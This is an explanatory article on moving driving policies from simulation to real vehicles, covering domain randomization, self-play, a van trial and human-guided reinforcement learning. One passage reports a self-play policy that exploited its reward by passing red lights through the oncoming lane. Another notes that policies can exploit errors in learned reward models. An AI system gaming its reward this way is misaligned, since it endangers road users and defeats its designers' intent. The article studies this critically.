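Domain randomization also works better for some simulator settings than for others. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) distinguishes properties that affect the right answer from those that don't. The colour of the car in front has no bearing on when to brake, so randomizing it teaches a policy to ignore colour without making it drive worse. Grip does affect when to brake. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 11 metres to stop on dry asphalt (a friction coefficient of 0.9) and about 33 metres on packed snow (0.3). A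 policy that can't detect which surface it is on has to use the same braking point for both.

Suppose that 5% of the simulated trips are slippery, and that braking late causes a crash on all of them. A prompt trip earns 1 point, a slow trip earns 0.9 and a crash loses 10. Braking late then averages 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, while braking early averages 0.9, so the policy learns to brake early everywhere and drives slowly even on dry roads. Domain randomization usually has this drawback, which grows as engineers widen the range of simulated conditions. But if a crash loses only 0.5 points, braking late averages 0.925, and the policy learns to brake late and crashes on every slippery trip, because training maximizes the average reward across conditions rather than the reward in each one.

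A policy with a memory can adapt to the road as it drives. If it brakes lightly and the car hardly slows, it can infer that the road is slippery and leave more room from then on. Some developers therefore use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but the policy still needs a safe opportunity to test the road's grip.

Some evidence from driving suggests that randomizing the physics helps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a simple simulator and tested them in CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complicated dynamics. During training, they multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, hidden from the policy. Policies trained without these factors steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

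*DriveZero* (2026) reports a small loss in benchmark score from adding disturbances to training. One of its policies averaged 92.29 points over six closed-loop evaluations when training included gaps in the policy's record of recent events, noise in the vehicle's motion and sudden braking by the car in front, compared with 93.11 without them. These scores don't measure how much training with the disturbances would help on a real car.

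A policy is also not protected against differences that nobody thought to include. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia aim to drive a real car in Tartu, but they sampled the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3. Even the lowest value is far above that of packed snow, which drivers there meet every winter.

### Translating images and hiding the difference

Randomization makes the policy ignore how a simulator looks. Image translation makes the simulated pictures look real, or the real ones look simulated. If engineers have matched pairs of simulated and real pictures, a network can learn the conversion directly, as one did for the miniature car in the previous section. Such pairs are scarce.

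CycleGAN, a widely used method, needs only a pile of simulated pictures and a separate pile of real ones. One network, *G*, turns simulated pictures into realistic ones, and another, *F*, does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the converted pictures from genuine ones, and *G* and *F* train to fool them. An extra penalty discourages the converters from changing the content:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{sim}}\left\|F(G(x))-x\right\| + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{real}}\left\|G(F(y))-y\right\|$$

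A simulated picture should come back unchanged after going through both converters. If *G* removed a pedestrian, *F* would have trouble restoring her, and the penalty for changing the picture would rise. But a distant pedestrian covers very few pixels, so the penalty for losing her is small, even though she matters more to the driving than the whole sky does. Huang and colleagues object on more practical grounds that such methods need a lot of real data and must be retrained whenever the vehicle changes.

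Developers can avoid converting pictures by giving the policy an input that looks the same in simulation and on real roads. This might be an overhead map or a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The input would show that a car is 12 metres ahead, but not whether it is shiny or muddy. Developers can do the same for commands by having the policy output a speed and a separate controller calculate how hard to press the pedal in each vehicle.

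This kind of interface moves the reality gap to the software that fills in the list or the map. If that software misses a cyclist, the policy can't detect the cyclist itself because it doesn't receive images. But engineers can measure and improve the software separately, without retraining the policy.

### Self-play on a very large scale

Simple inputs also make very large amounts of practice affordable. In *self-play*, a policy practises among copies of itself, so the simulated traffic becomes more skilled as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used one network of six million parameters for every moving road user in Gigaflow, including pedestrians and cyclists. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, which cost less than $8,000 at the stated rate.

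The training used no recordings of human driving. The simulator applied domain randomization to behaviour by giving each road user its own random weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and so on, and hiding them from the others. Some drivers were careful, some tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Because a policy can't observe which kind of driver is approaching, it has to handle all of them.

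With no further training, the policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, two of which use recorded real scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that it drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. They compare this with an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But the policy's figure comes from its own simulator. They had reduced the noise and set every road user to put safety first, so the other drivers were all cautious copies of the policy.

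The policy did less well among other kinds of driver. On Waymax, a benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest came from erratic simulated drivers or from scenes that began with a collision. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so those five occurred in under 4,410 kilometres, a rate of more than one per 900 kilometres. The scenes are busier than ordinary driving and contain sensing errors, so this isn't an accident rate for a real car either, but it is far higher than one incident in 3 million kilometres.

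Copies of one policy can also develop driving conventions that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which one car on a main road met another at a stop line, which they treated as a sign to yield. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one case. Two copies can avoid each other this way, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not slow down.

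The policy treated pedestrians in a similar way. It stopped in 39% of cases when someone was waiting at a crosswalk. It also learned to pass a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalized only crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the likely reasons for its poor benchmark scores. On CARLA's standard test routes, their better-travelled policy scored 29 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. It was also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, so more training might remove some of these faults, but the reward would still give a larger policy no incentive to follow a rule it leaves out.

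Several groups have tried to correct such habits. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real use, and adds a reward for acting as a model of human driving predicts. In Gigaflow, every road user moves according to the same simplified model of a steered vehicle, so a pedestrian cannot step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) therefore gives pedestrians and cyclists their own dynamics.

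*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with 100 training maps, adding half an hour of human driving reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Using 10,000 maps and no human driving reduced it to 3.2%, which supports the argument for variety. *DriveZero*, however, found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

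Gigaflow's policy has not driven a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who worked entirely in simulation, say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until developers add methods for transferring them. Their simulator also leaves out most of perception. The Tartu group intends its policy for a real car but says that the collision rates are still too high and that it must first train the policy with hidden objects and detection errors.

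Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, address the perception problem. They train a teacher policy by self-play, with lists of objects as its input. A student policy then drives through a simulated world of plain coloured boxes, which it sees as camera images, and learns to do what the teacher would have done in each situation. Finally, they use matched simulated and real images to retrain the part of the student that interprets images, and leave the part that makes driving decisions unchanged.

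On HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic scenes, the resulting policy scored 38.5, just ahead of the 38.1 scored by the best version of the same planner trained on human driving. On the most extreme scenes, it scored 21.6, below the 25.8 and 32.5 scored by two versions trained on human driving. These are benchmark results, and published accounts of a self-play policy controlling a full-size car are hard to find, although companies may have run such trials privately.

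### From CARLA to a full-size van

Sim2Real-AD put a simulation-trained policy in control of a full-size vehicle, an electric Ford E-Transit van. Huang and colleagues started with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in one small CARLA town. Part of its reward came from a vision-language model, which relates pictures to written descriptions such as "clear road". They used this model only in training, so the policy on the van is a small network that takes about 2 milliseconds per decision.

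The original policy relied on CARLA's perfect overhead map. To replace it, the researchers built a bridge from the van's front camera. A standard network labels each pixel of the image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The software then projects the labels onto the ground, assuming that the ground is flat. If the camera is at height *h* and sees a point on the road at an angle θ below the horizon, the point's distance is

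$$D = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The van's camera is 1.7 metres high, so a point 20 metres away appears only 4.9 degrees below the horizon. If the van tilts by one degree, for example under braking, and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimated distance to that point is wrong by about three to five metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. For a point five metres away, the error is only about 30 centimetres.

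The resulting map is poor. Huang and colleagues compared it with the perfect map on 200 CARLA frames. The area that both maps marked as road, divided by the area that either did, was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same ratio was below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, so the map almost never put them in exactly the right place. On the van, the road area hardly flickered from one frame to the next, which helps with smooth steering but doesn't show that the map was accurate.

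The researchers also changed the policy's commands. Instead of a steering angle and a pedal position, it outputs the curvature κ of the path it wants (one divided by the radius of the turn) and a speed. A simple formula converts the curvature into a wheel angle δ for a vehicle with wheelbase *L*:

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

For a turn with a radius of 20 metres, the CARLA car needs a steering angle of 8.2 degrees because its wheelbase is 2.875 metres, while the van needs 10.4 degrees because its wheelbase is 3.67 metres. If the policy had output 8.2 degrees directly, the van would have run wide, with a turning radius of about 25 metres. A separate controller adjusts throttle and brake to reach the target speed. Calibrating the camera and both controls took about half an hour and needed no real driving data for training.

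Huang and colleagues trained the policy in two phases because an early attempt to introduce the new map and commands together was unstable. For about a million steps, the policy learned the new commands while it still had the perfect map. For another half a million, it kept those commands and trained with the camera-based map, still in CARLA. This second phase leaves the map uncorrected and gives the policy a chance to learn to drive with the same faults that the van's map has.

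They compared four arrangements on ten simulated routes. In direct transfer, the original policy receives the camera-based map with no preparation.

| Policy | Success | Collisions per route | Distance per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, perfect map | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |
| New commands, perfect map | 37% | 0.30 | 118 m |
| New commands, camera map (deployable) | 27% | 0.30 | 100 m |
| Direct transfer | 20% | 0.20 | 84 m |

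The deployable policy lost more than half of the original's success rate. It succeeded in 8 of its 30 test episodes, collided in 9 and ran a red light in 13. Huang and colleagues report a 35% relative gain over direct transfer, but direct transfer's 20% success rate equals 6 episodes in 30, so the difference is two episodes. The deployable policy also collided more often than direct transfer, about once every 330 metres compared with once every 420. The better reason for the bridge is that direct transfer could not have run on the van, because its commands apply only to CARLA's car.

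### The trials on the van

On 23 December 2025, the researchers tested the van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, with a safety driver on board. The policy followed a car in 18 of 20 trials, passed a parked vehicle and cones in 16 of 20, and handled a stop sign correctly in 15 of 20, some with a pedestrian near the crosswalk. The van followed a prerecorded route, and a separate safety layer limited its speed to 15 kilometres an hour.

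The van's success rates of 90%, 80% and 75% are far above the 27% in simulation, but the tasks were too different for this to show that the van drove better than the simulated car or that the reality gap has closed. The simulated routes had traffic lights and 80 other road users, including motorcycles that cut in, while each trial on the van presented one isolated problem. The most common failure in simulation was running a red light, which none of the van's scenarios tested. To measure the performance gap, the researchers could rebuild the three scenarios in CARLA and run the same policy there at the same speed.

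Low speed also makes steering errors harder to notice. By the paper's formula, a constant error ε in curvature can move a vehicle sideways by up to *v*²*T*²ε/2 after *T* seconds at speed *v*. An error of 0.005 per metre bends a straight path into a circle with a radius of 200 metres. After two uncorrected seconds, the van is 17 centimetres off its path at 15 kilometres an hour, but 1.9 metres off and probably in another lane at 50.

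Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept on one vehicle, at one site, on one day, and say the results are not directly comparable with the simulated ones. With only 20 trials, a success rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%. They read the results as evidence that the policy can cope with a real camera and a real van, not that it can drive in new or more complicated places. In four CARLA towns where it had never trained, the policy succeeded on at most 10% of routes, as did the original policy. The original still had its perfect map there, so better sensing alone would not have helped.

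The most informative comparison on the van is with a second policy, VLM-RL, which used the same bridge but had learned from a simpler reward based on single images. It succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 16 of its 20 trials, against 4 of 20 for the main policy. The main policy's one other failure there was therefore a trial in which it stayed safe but didn't finish in time. The difference between the two policies at the stop sign is too large to be chance, and it suggests that something learned in simulation carried over to the road. However, the safety driver still had to intervene in one in five of the main policy's trials there, even though the van was slow enough for a cyclist to keep up easily.

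It is less clear what the policy was responding to. Before the trials, the researchers fed the policy recorded images from the van's camera. At the stop sign with a pedestrian, its average requested speed fell from 32.4 to 30.0 kilometres an hour when a separate detector registered the hazard. Both speeds are double the van's limit, so on average the limit would have hidden the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a replay can't show how the policy behaves in closed loop, and VLM-RL's failures show that the safety layer couldn't handle the stop sign by itself. But the replay gives little reason to think that the policy responded strongly to pedestrians.

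### What the transfer guarantee permits

*Sim2Real-AD* also contains a theorem, which its authors call a transfer guarantee. It says that the policy's expected total reward on the van can fall short of its simulated reward by no more than the sum of three terms. The first two depend on errors in the map and errors in following the requested curvature. The remaining term covers whatever difference is left between what the policy observed in its second training phase and what it observes on the road:

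$$\text{permitted loss} = \frac{2R_{\max}\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward at one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The *total variation distance*, *d*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of observations give to any one event. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The denominator is squared because unfamiliar observations do harm in two ways. They worsen the commands at each step, and those commands take the vehicle into different situations.

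To see how much the theorem promises, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and *d* is 0.01. The permitted loss is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200. But the largest total reward that any policy could earn is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A guarantee that a policy will lose no more than 200 points out of 100 rules nothing out, and a van that crashed at once would satisfy it. In general, the permitted loss is smaller than the largest possible reward only if

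$$d < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

which is 0.005 in this example. The researchers trained with γ = 0.98, which raises the limit to 0.01. At 20 decisions a second, that value of γ gives most of the weight to roughly the next two and a half seconds, so a guarantee covering a whole trip would need a far smaller *d*.

The theorem still shows which errors to reduce, and if all of them fell to zero, the real and simulated rewards would be equal. But it has no term for real drivers and pedestrians who behave differently from CARLA's, so it could not guarantee a safe trip even with a perfect camera and perfect steering.

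Huang and colleagues give no measured value for *d*, but they could test whether it is small enough by training a classifier to tell camera-based maps made in CARLA from those made on the van. With equal numbers of each, no classifier can be right more often than (1 + *d*)/2, so if *d* were 0.01, the best one would be right at most 50.5% of the time. An accuracy of 60% would prove that *d* is at least 0.2. At *d* = 0.2, the permitted loss would be 1,000 points, while the largest possible reward is 50.

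## The case for human guidance while the policy trains in simulation

A policy can handle every variation of a simulator and still learn only the behavior that its reward encourages. The self-play policy that Sisask and colleagues trained used the oncoming lane to drive around a stop line, because their simulator penalized only crossing the line. A person watching would probably have taken control the first time this happened.

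Some developers want to train the policy on a human driver's reactions. Most drivers know how much room to give a wobbling cyclist, but few could write it down as a weighted sum. In a simulator they can show it by taking over, and if they do so too late, the simulation only has to be restarted. Guidance should also reduce the amount of practice the policy needs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, point out that an unguided learner has to fail many times before it finds a workable way to drive, while a person understands the task from the start.

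### The takeover rule and what the learner does with the data

In most of this work, people guide the policy through takeovers. The command that the car carries out at time *t* is

$$a_t = I(s_t)\,a_t^{\text{human}} + \left(1-I(s_t)\right)a_t^{\text{policy}}$$

where *I* is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. If the policy steers 10 degrees left while the person steers 5 degrees right, the car goes 5 degrees right. The two commands never blend.

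The computer stores every step in a *replay buffer*, recording the situation, the command carried out, the reward, the next situation and the value of *I*. It draws batches of these steps to train two neural networks. The value network, *Q*, estimates how much reward will follow a given command in a given situation. The policy network learns to pick commands with high *Q* values.

When the policy was driving, this is ordinary trial and error. When the person was driving, the value network learns from the person's command in the same way, but the policy network may fail to follow. Suppose the policy squeezes past a parked van on the right and the person passes it on the left. The value network learns that left is better. The policy network improves in small steps from its current command, though, and every command between right and left points at the van. To get it across, researchers add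 an imitation term to the quantity that the policy network minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s_t,a_t) + I(s_t)\,\omega\left(a_t-\mu(s_t)\right)^2\right]$$

Here μ is the command the current policy would choose. On human-driven steps, the squared term pulls μ toward the person's action, and the weight ω sets how strongly.

### Hug-DRL

Wu, Huang and two co-authors at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore developed an early version of this approach, called Hug-DRL (for human-guided deep reinforcement learning). They posted it in April 2021 as *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) and published it in a journal two years later. Earlier methods used a fixed ω. Hug-DRL computes it for each step:

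$$\omega = \lambda^{k}\left(\max\left[e^{\,Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_t,\mu(s_t))},\,1\right]-1\right)$$

The exponent, the *Q-advantage*, is the estimated gain from doing what the person did instead of what the policy would do. If the gain is 1, the expression in brackets is 1.72. If the person's command looks no better than the policy's, the expression is 0 and the policy doesn't imitate the person at all. λ is slightly below 1 and *k* counts the training episodes, so the person's influence fades over the course of training. With λ at 0.99, that influence would drop to 37% of its starting value by episode 100.

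The researchers recruited 40 people aged 21 to 34 and sat them at a steering wheel in front of three monitors. The simulated car had to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing. Turning the wheel by more than five degrees started a takeover, and keeping it still for 0.2 seconds returned control to the car, so a driver who held the wheel steady through a long swerve would have given up control without meaning to.

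In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers guided the training, which lasted 500 episodes. They could watch only 30 of every 100 episodes because the monitors were off for the rest. The guided policy's final reward was 34.4% better than the unguided policy's. By the paper's measure of efficiency, the guided policy matched the unguided policy's final reward after about 133 episodes.

Wu and colleagues then tested the policies in five simulated scenarios not used in training. The Hug-DRL policy completed every run, and the unguided policy completed 84.6%. Policies trained with two older methods of using takeovers did worse than the unguided policy, completing 76.9% and 65.3%. These percentages fit 26 runs, so Hug-DRL probably completed four more runs than the unguided policy. Wu and colleagues attribute the older methods' lower scores to bad human actions that disturbed the training and made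 the policies less robust.

The paper also concludes that the people giving guidance need no special skill. Training sessions with practised participants averaged a reward of −0.21, and sessions with unpractised ones averaged −0.48. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), but it is larger than the standard deviation of either group, and each group had only ten people. The comparison of drivers with and without a licence had only five people in each group. These samples are too small to show that skill doesn't matter.

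Hug-DRL has two problems as a test of whether people can teach caution. The policy controlled only the steering, so nobody could teach it to slow down. The weight ω also depends on *Q*, which predicts the hand-written reward. Suppose a driver gives a cyclist an extra metre, and the reward adds nothing for the space but subtracts a little for the swerve. Once *Q* is accurate, the Q-advantage is negative, ω is 0, and the policy doesn't learn the caution that the reward left out.

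The paper also subtracts 10 points at the first step of each takeover, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which people take the wheel, whatever their reason. If a participant takes over out of boredom, the penalty could teach the policy to avoid good driving. A later driving study in simulation, *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), uses a similar penalty and explicitly assumes that people intervene only when the policy is driving badly.

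Hug-DRL was trained and tested only in simulation, so its results can't measure the gap between simulated and real-road performance. They show that guidance can speed up training and, with the right method, produce a policy that performs better in new simulated scenes.

### From the simulator to a real vehicle

The same laboratory followed with *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning With Sim-to-Real Transfer for Autonomous Navigation* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which trained an unmanned ground vehicle in simulation to reach a goal without hitting anything and then ran the policy on real vehicles. The method includes human actions in the learning objective, adjusts the reward when a person intervenes, and gives human-driven steps priority when sampling from the replay buffer. For example, if 500 of 10,000 stored steps are human-driven and each is three times as likely to be sampled as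 any other step, they make up 14% of the training examples instead of 5%. A developer can therefore give human actions more influence by making the policy imitate them more closely or by replaying them more often.

The test on a real vehicle had three parts. First, the vehicle drove to a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, both indoors and outdoors. Second, the researchers changed the type of vehicle, the way it moved and the information it received, to see whether the policy could cope. Third, they put the vehicle in a situation that the policy had not trained for, where it would have collided. A person took over remotely, and the policy learned from the demonstration on the spot. The videos of these runs on Wu and colleagues' project page show that the policy can work on a real vehicle, but not how often it does.

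According to *A Digital Twin Framework for Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Self-Improvement* (2024), the Nanyang researchers added human takeovers on the vehicle after deployment because their method performed differently in simulation and in real life. If that was the reason, guidance in the simulator had not closed the gap. It is also hard to tell how much that guidance contributed to the successful runs, because the policy received "denoised" images, which the researchers had designed to make simulation and reality look more alike.

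In *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) refine the weighting by estimating the Q-advantage with several value networks instead of one. A single network is least reliable for commands that the policy rarely tries, which often include a person's corrections. Combining several networks reduces their individual errors, but not errors that they all share. The method uses the combined estimate to train the networks and to decide which steps to replay. It relies on people most early in training, then lets the policy explore more on its own.

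On three safety-critical driving tasks, sample efficiency was 167% better than with standard reinforcement learning, and performance was 14% better than with an existing human-guided method. If sample efficiency means the amount of practice needed to reach a given score, the policy needed about 37% as much as with standard reinforcement learning. Neither figure compares simulation with the road. The researchers also deployed the policy on a real autonomous vehicle. They had done the same with an earlier version, tested on lane changes and overtaking, in *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning Using Multi Q-Advantage for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). But the 2026 transfer also used domain randomization and a cleaned-up semantic image, and either might have been enough without human guidance. To find out, the researchers would have to transfer an unguided policy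 to the same vehicle through the same pipeline.

The value of faster training depends on the simulator. Gigaflow costs less than $5 per million kilometres, so $20 of a person's time would buy at least 4 million kilometres of unguided practice. Simulators that render camera images are far slower, so an hour of a person's guidance can save a lot of computing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* that human-guided methods often need so much intervention that costs rise and efficiency falls. Their method, which learns from proxy values (described in the next section), is meant to need less intervention.

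### ParkingWorld

In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) put guided and unguided policies on the same real car, a Changan CS55. They scanned underground garages with a hand-held device and used Gaussian splatting to turn the scans into five simulated scenes with 239 parking spaces. A person at a computer made all the corrections, watching the simulated car from above, setting its speed and steering with a mouse, and changing direction with the keyboard.

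Training started from REAP-SAC, a policy that had already learned to park without human help. When the car hit something, ran out of time or strayed too far, the simulator put it back where the policy had last taken control. The operator then showed how to park from there and could try again after a failed attempt. The computer saved only corrections that ended with the car in its space. It then drew training steps in pairs, often one from a failure and one from the correction of that failure. This rewinding is possible only in a simulator, because on a road the person has to rescue the car from wherever it is.

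For comparison, the researchers trained another policy, ParkingHIL, with human takeovers organized in a more standard way. They tested each policy 200 times in simulation and 20 times on the car.

| Policy | Human guidance | Success in simulation | Success on the car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP-SAC | None | 68.5% | 55% | 13.5 points |
| ParkingHIL | Takeovers | 72% | 65% | 7 points |
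| ParkingWorld | Takeovers and rewinding | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

At face value, guidance cut the performance gap almost in half. This is the most direct evidence for the view, but it is weak. Each trial on the car counts for 5 points, so the guided policies' smaller gaps depend on little more than one parking attempt each. Even the larger difference on the car, 16 successes for ParkingWorld and 11 for REAP-SAC, would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the two policies were equally good.

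The simulated results are firmer, and they suggest that most of the improvement came from rewinding. Ordinary takeovers raised successes from 137 to 144 out of 200, which could easily be luck. With rewinding, there were 176. However, ParkingWorld also had more training than REAP-SAC, and no policy in the comparison received the same extra training without a person's help.

Much of the unguided policy's drop in performance on the real car came from failing to finish within the time limit, which happened in 9.5% of simulated trials and 30% of real ones. ParkingWorld's rate rose from 8% to 15%. Collision rates are harder to compare because the simulated rates count contact, while the real ones count near-collisions noted by the driver.

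Yu and colleagues report that as human guidance increases, performance rises quickly, peaks, and can then decline, although it stays above that of the unguided policy. As corrections accumulate, the training examples contain more situations in which someone had to step in, and the policy starts to copy the jerky steering of a person using a mouse and keyboard. Yu and colleagues expect a steering wheel and pedals to work better.

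### Ratings and preferences

People can also guide a policy without driving. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *GUIDE*, had 50 participants watch a computer play and move a mouse up or down to show how well it was doing. The program adds this rating to the reward at each step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{environment}} + r_t^{\text{human}}$$

Rating the policy's driving puts a person's judgement into the reward. A low rating can penalize a close pass even if the environment's reward counts the trip as a success. The rater doesn't have to react in time to prevent a mistake or know how to correct it.

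Timing still matters because a rating refers to something that has already happened. GUIDE assumes a constant delay between the event and the rating. If the program assumes one second but a rater takes half a second, then at 50 kilometres an hour it applies the rating to a stretch of road seven metres too early.

While the person rates, a second network learns to predict the ratings, then replaces the person so that training can continue. After ten minutes of human feedback, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with standard reinforcement learning. But the tasks were bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, where a mistake in judging does little harm. In driving, researchers have tried scored feedback on simulated obstacle avoidance, but the Nanyang group chose takeovers for Hug-DRL. They argued that ratings work poorly in complex tasks where explicit assessments are unavailable,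 and that direct control could train a policy more efficiently.

Ji and Chen, in *Pref-GUIDE*, point to another weakness, which is that numerical ratings are often noisy and inconsistent. Someone who has just watched a near miss may give a high score to driving that seemed mediocre five minutes earlier. A preference between two clips avoids this because it needs no consistent scale. In the usual model, the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

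$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where *R* is the total reward that a network assigns to each clip. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's choices. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model expects people to choose A 88% of the time. The drawback is that each answer carries little information. If a driver prefers one ten-second clip because the car in the other braked late, the answer doesn't identify the braking as the reason, and the network needs many more comparisons to find it.

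In both methods, the policy trains against a learned imitation of a person. Reinforcement learning can exploit mistakes in that imitation, as it exploits mistakes in the simulator. For example, a network trained only on ratings of slow driving may give a high score to a dangerous manoeuvre at speed.

### What a person at a screen can correct

A person in a simulator can correct only the errors that occur there. If the simulator doesn't reproduce camera glare, the policy never misses a pedestrian because of it, so the person never takes over to correct that mistake and their guidance can't teach the policy to handle glare.

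Human caution can still protect against some errors that the person doesn't know about. The invented policy from the first section stops one metre behind the car in front in simulation, but needs another 1.4 metres on a real road because the simulated brakes respond too soon. Most people would find one metre uncomfortably close even on a screen. If their takeovers taught the policy to leave three metres, it would stop on the real road with 1.6 metres to spare, even though nobody had noticed the fault in the simulated brakes. But a policy that weaves because the real steering responds late needs to learn about the delay, and leaving more room wouldn't teach it that.

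Researchers could measure this protection cheaply by training guided and unguided policies in the same simulator, making an unannounced change to the brakes or tyres, and comparing how much each policy's performance drops. The guided policy's performance should drop less if people teach it a useful safety margin. If both drop equally, guidance has only sped up training.

The argument also assumes that people judge risk on a screen as they would on a road. In a simulator they feel no braking and know nobody can get hurt, so they might let the policy take chances that would frighten them in a car. They might also intervene too early because distances are hard to judge on a monitor. In ParkingWorld the operator watched from above. A person with that view can steer around a pillar that the car's cameras can't see, but the policy then has to imitate the command without the information that explains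 it.

Neither Hug-DRL nor ParkingWorld compared takeovers on a screen with takeovers in a vehicle. A closed track would be enough for a first test. The same drivers could watch the same policy approach a foam obstacle, once from the driver's seat and once in a simulated copy of the track. If they took over 12 metres from the real obstacle but only 8 metres from the simulated one, a policy trained on the simulator takeovers would learn a margin about 4 metres too small at that speed.

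## The case for human correction on the real vehicle

A person can't use a simulator to correct mistakes that occur only on real roads. Some researchers argue that only the real world contains everything the simulator left out, so they let the policy drive a real vehicle while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The policy then learns from those takeovers.

A person can correct a policy without knowing what the simulator got wrong. The invented policy from the first section brakes too late because its simulated brakes had too little delay. To repair the simulator, an engineer would have to suspect the brakes and measure the delay, whereas a safety driver only has to notice that the car is closing in too fast and press the pedal. If the policy learns to brake when the driver did, it allows for the delay even though nobody has identified it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024)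 make this argument for robot arms in *TRANSIC*. Engineers seldom know in advance which differences between simulation and reality will matter, but a person who helps the robot finish its task in the real world corrects for the ones that do.

### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Correcting the policy while it drives also addresses the main weakness of pure imitation, the drift into situations that the recordings don't cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the worst case. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own driving, and a bad step costs at most 1. Over a trip of *T* steps, its expected total cost *J* obeys

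$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where π* is the expert. One factor of *T* counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that can go wrong after it. For example, suppose a policy makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps while it is in its lane, and never finds its way back after leaving it. On a one-minute trip of 600 steps, it spends about 18 steps out of its lane on average. On a two-minute trip the average is about 69, nearly four times as many.

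Ross and his co-authors' remedy is called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the computer trains a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy drives. For every situation it gets into, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken.
3. The computer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
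4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, the researchers keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drifts 40 centimetres to the right in step 2, the expert labels that position "steer left", which gives the next policy an example of how to return. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in places that a better one would never reach.

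With labels of this kind, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own driving, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can undo any mistake within five steps, *u* is 5. With the same error rate of one in 10,000, the extra cost is at most 0.3 bad steps on the one-minute trip and 0.6 on the two-minute trip. Doubling the length now only doubles the cost.

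However, the improvement depends on the mistakes being reversible. For an irreversible mistake, such as hitting a pedestrian, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound again grows with the square of *T*, so the guarantee is weakest for the most serious mistakes. The proof for DAgger also assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which neural networks generally don't have, and many rounds of training, roughly in proportion to *uT*.

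In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the right steering for each image. Plain copying didn't improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, plain copying often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped well before reaching one, so the policy had no example of what to do right next to it.

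### Letting the driver choose when to take over

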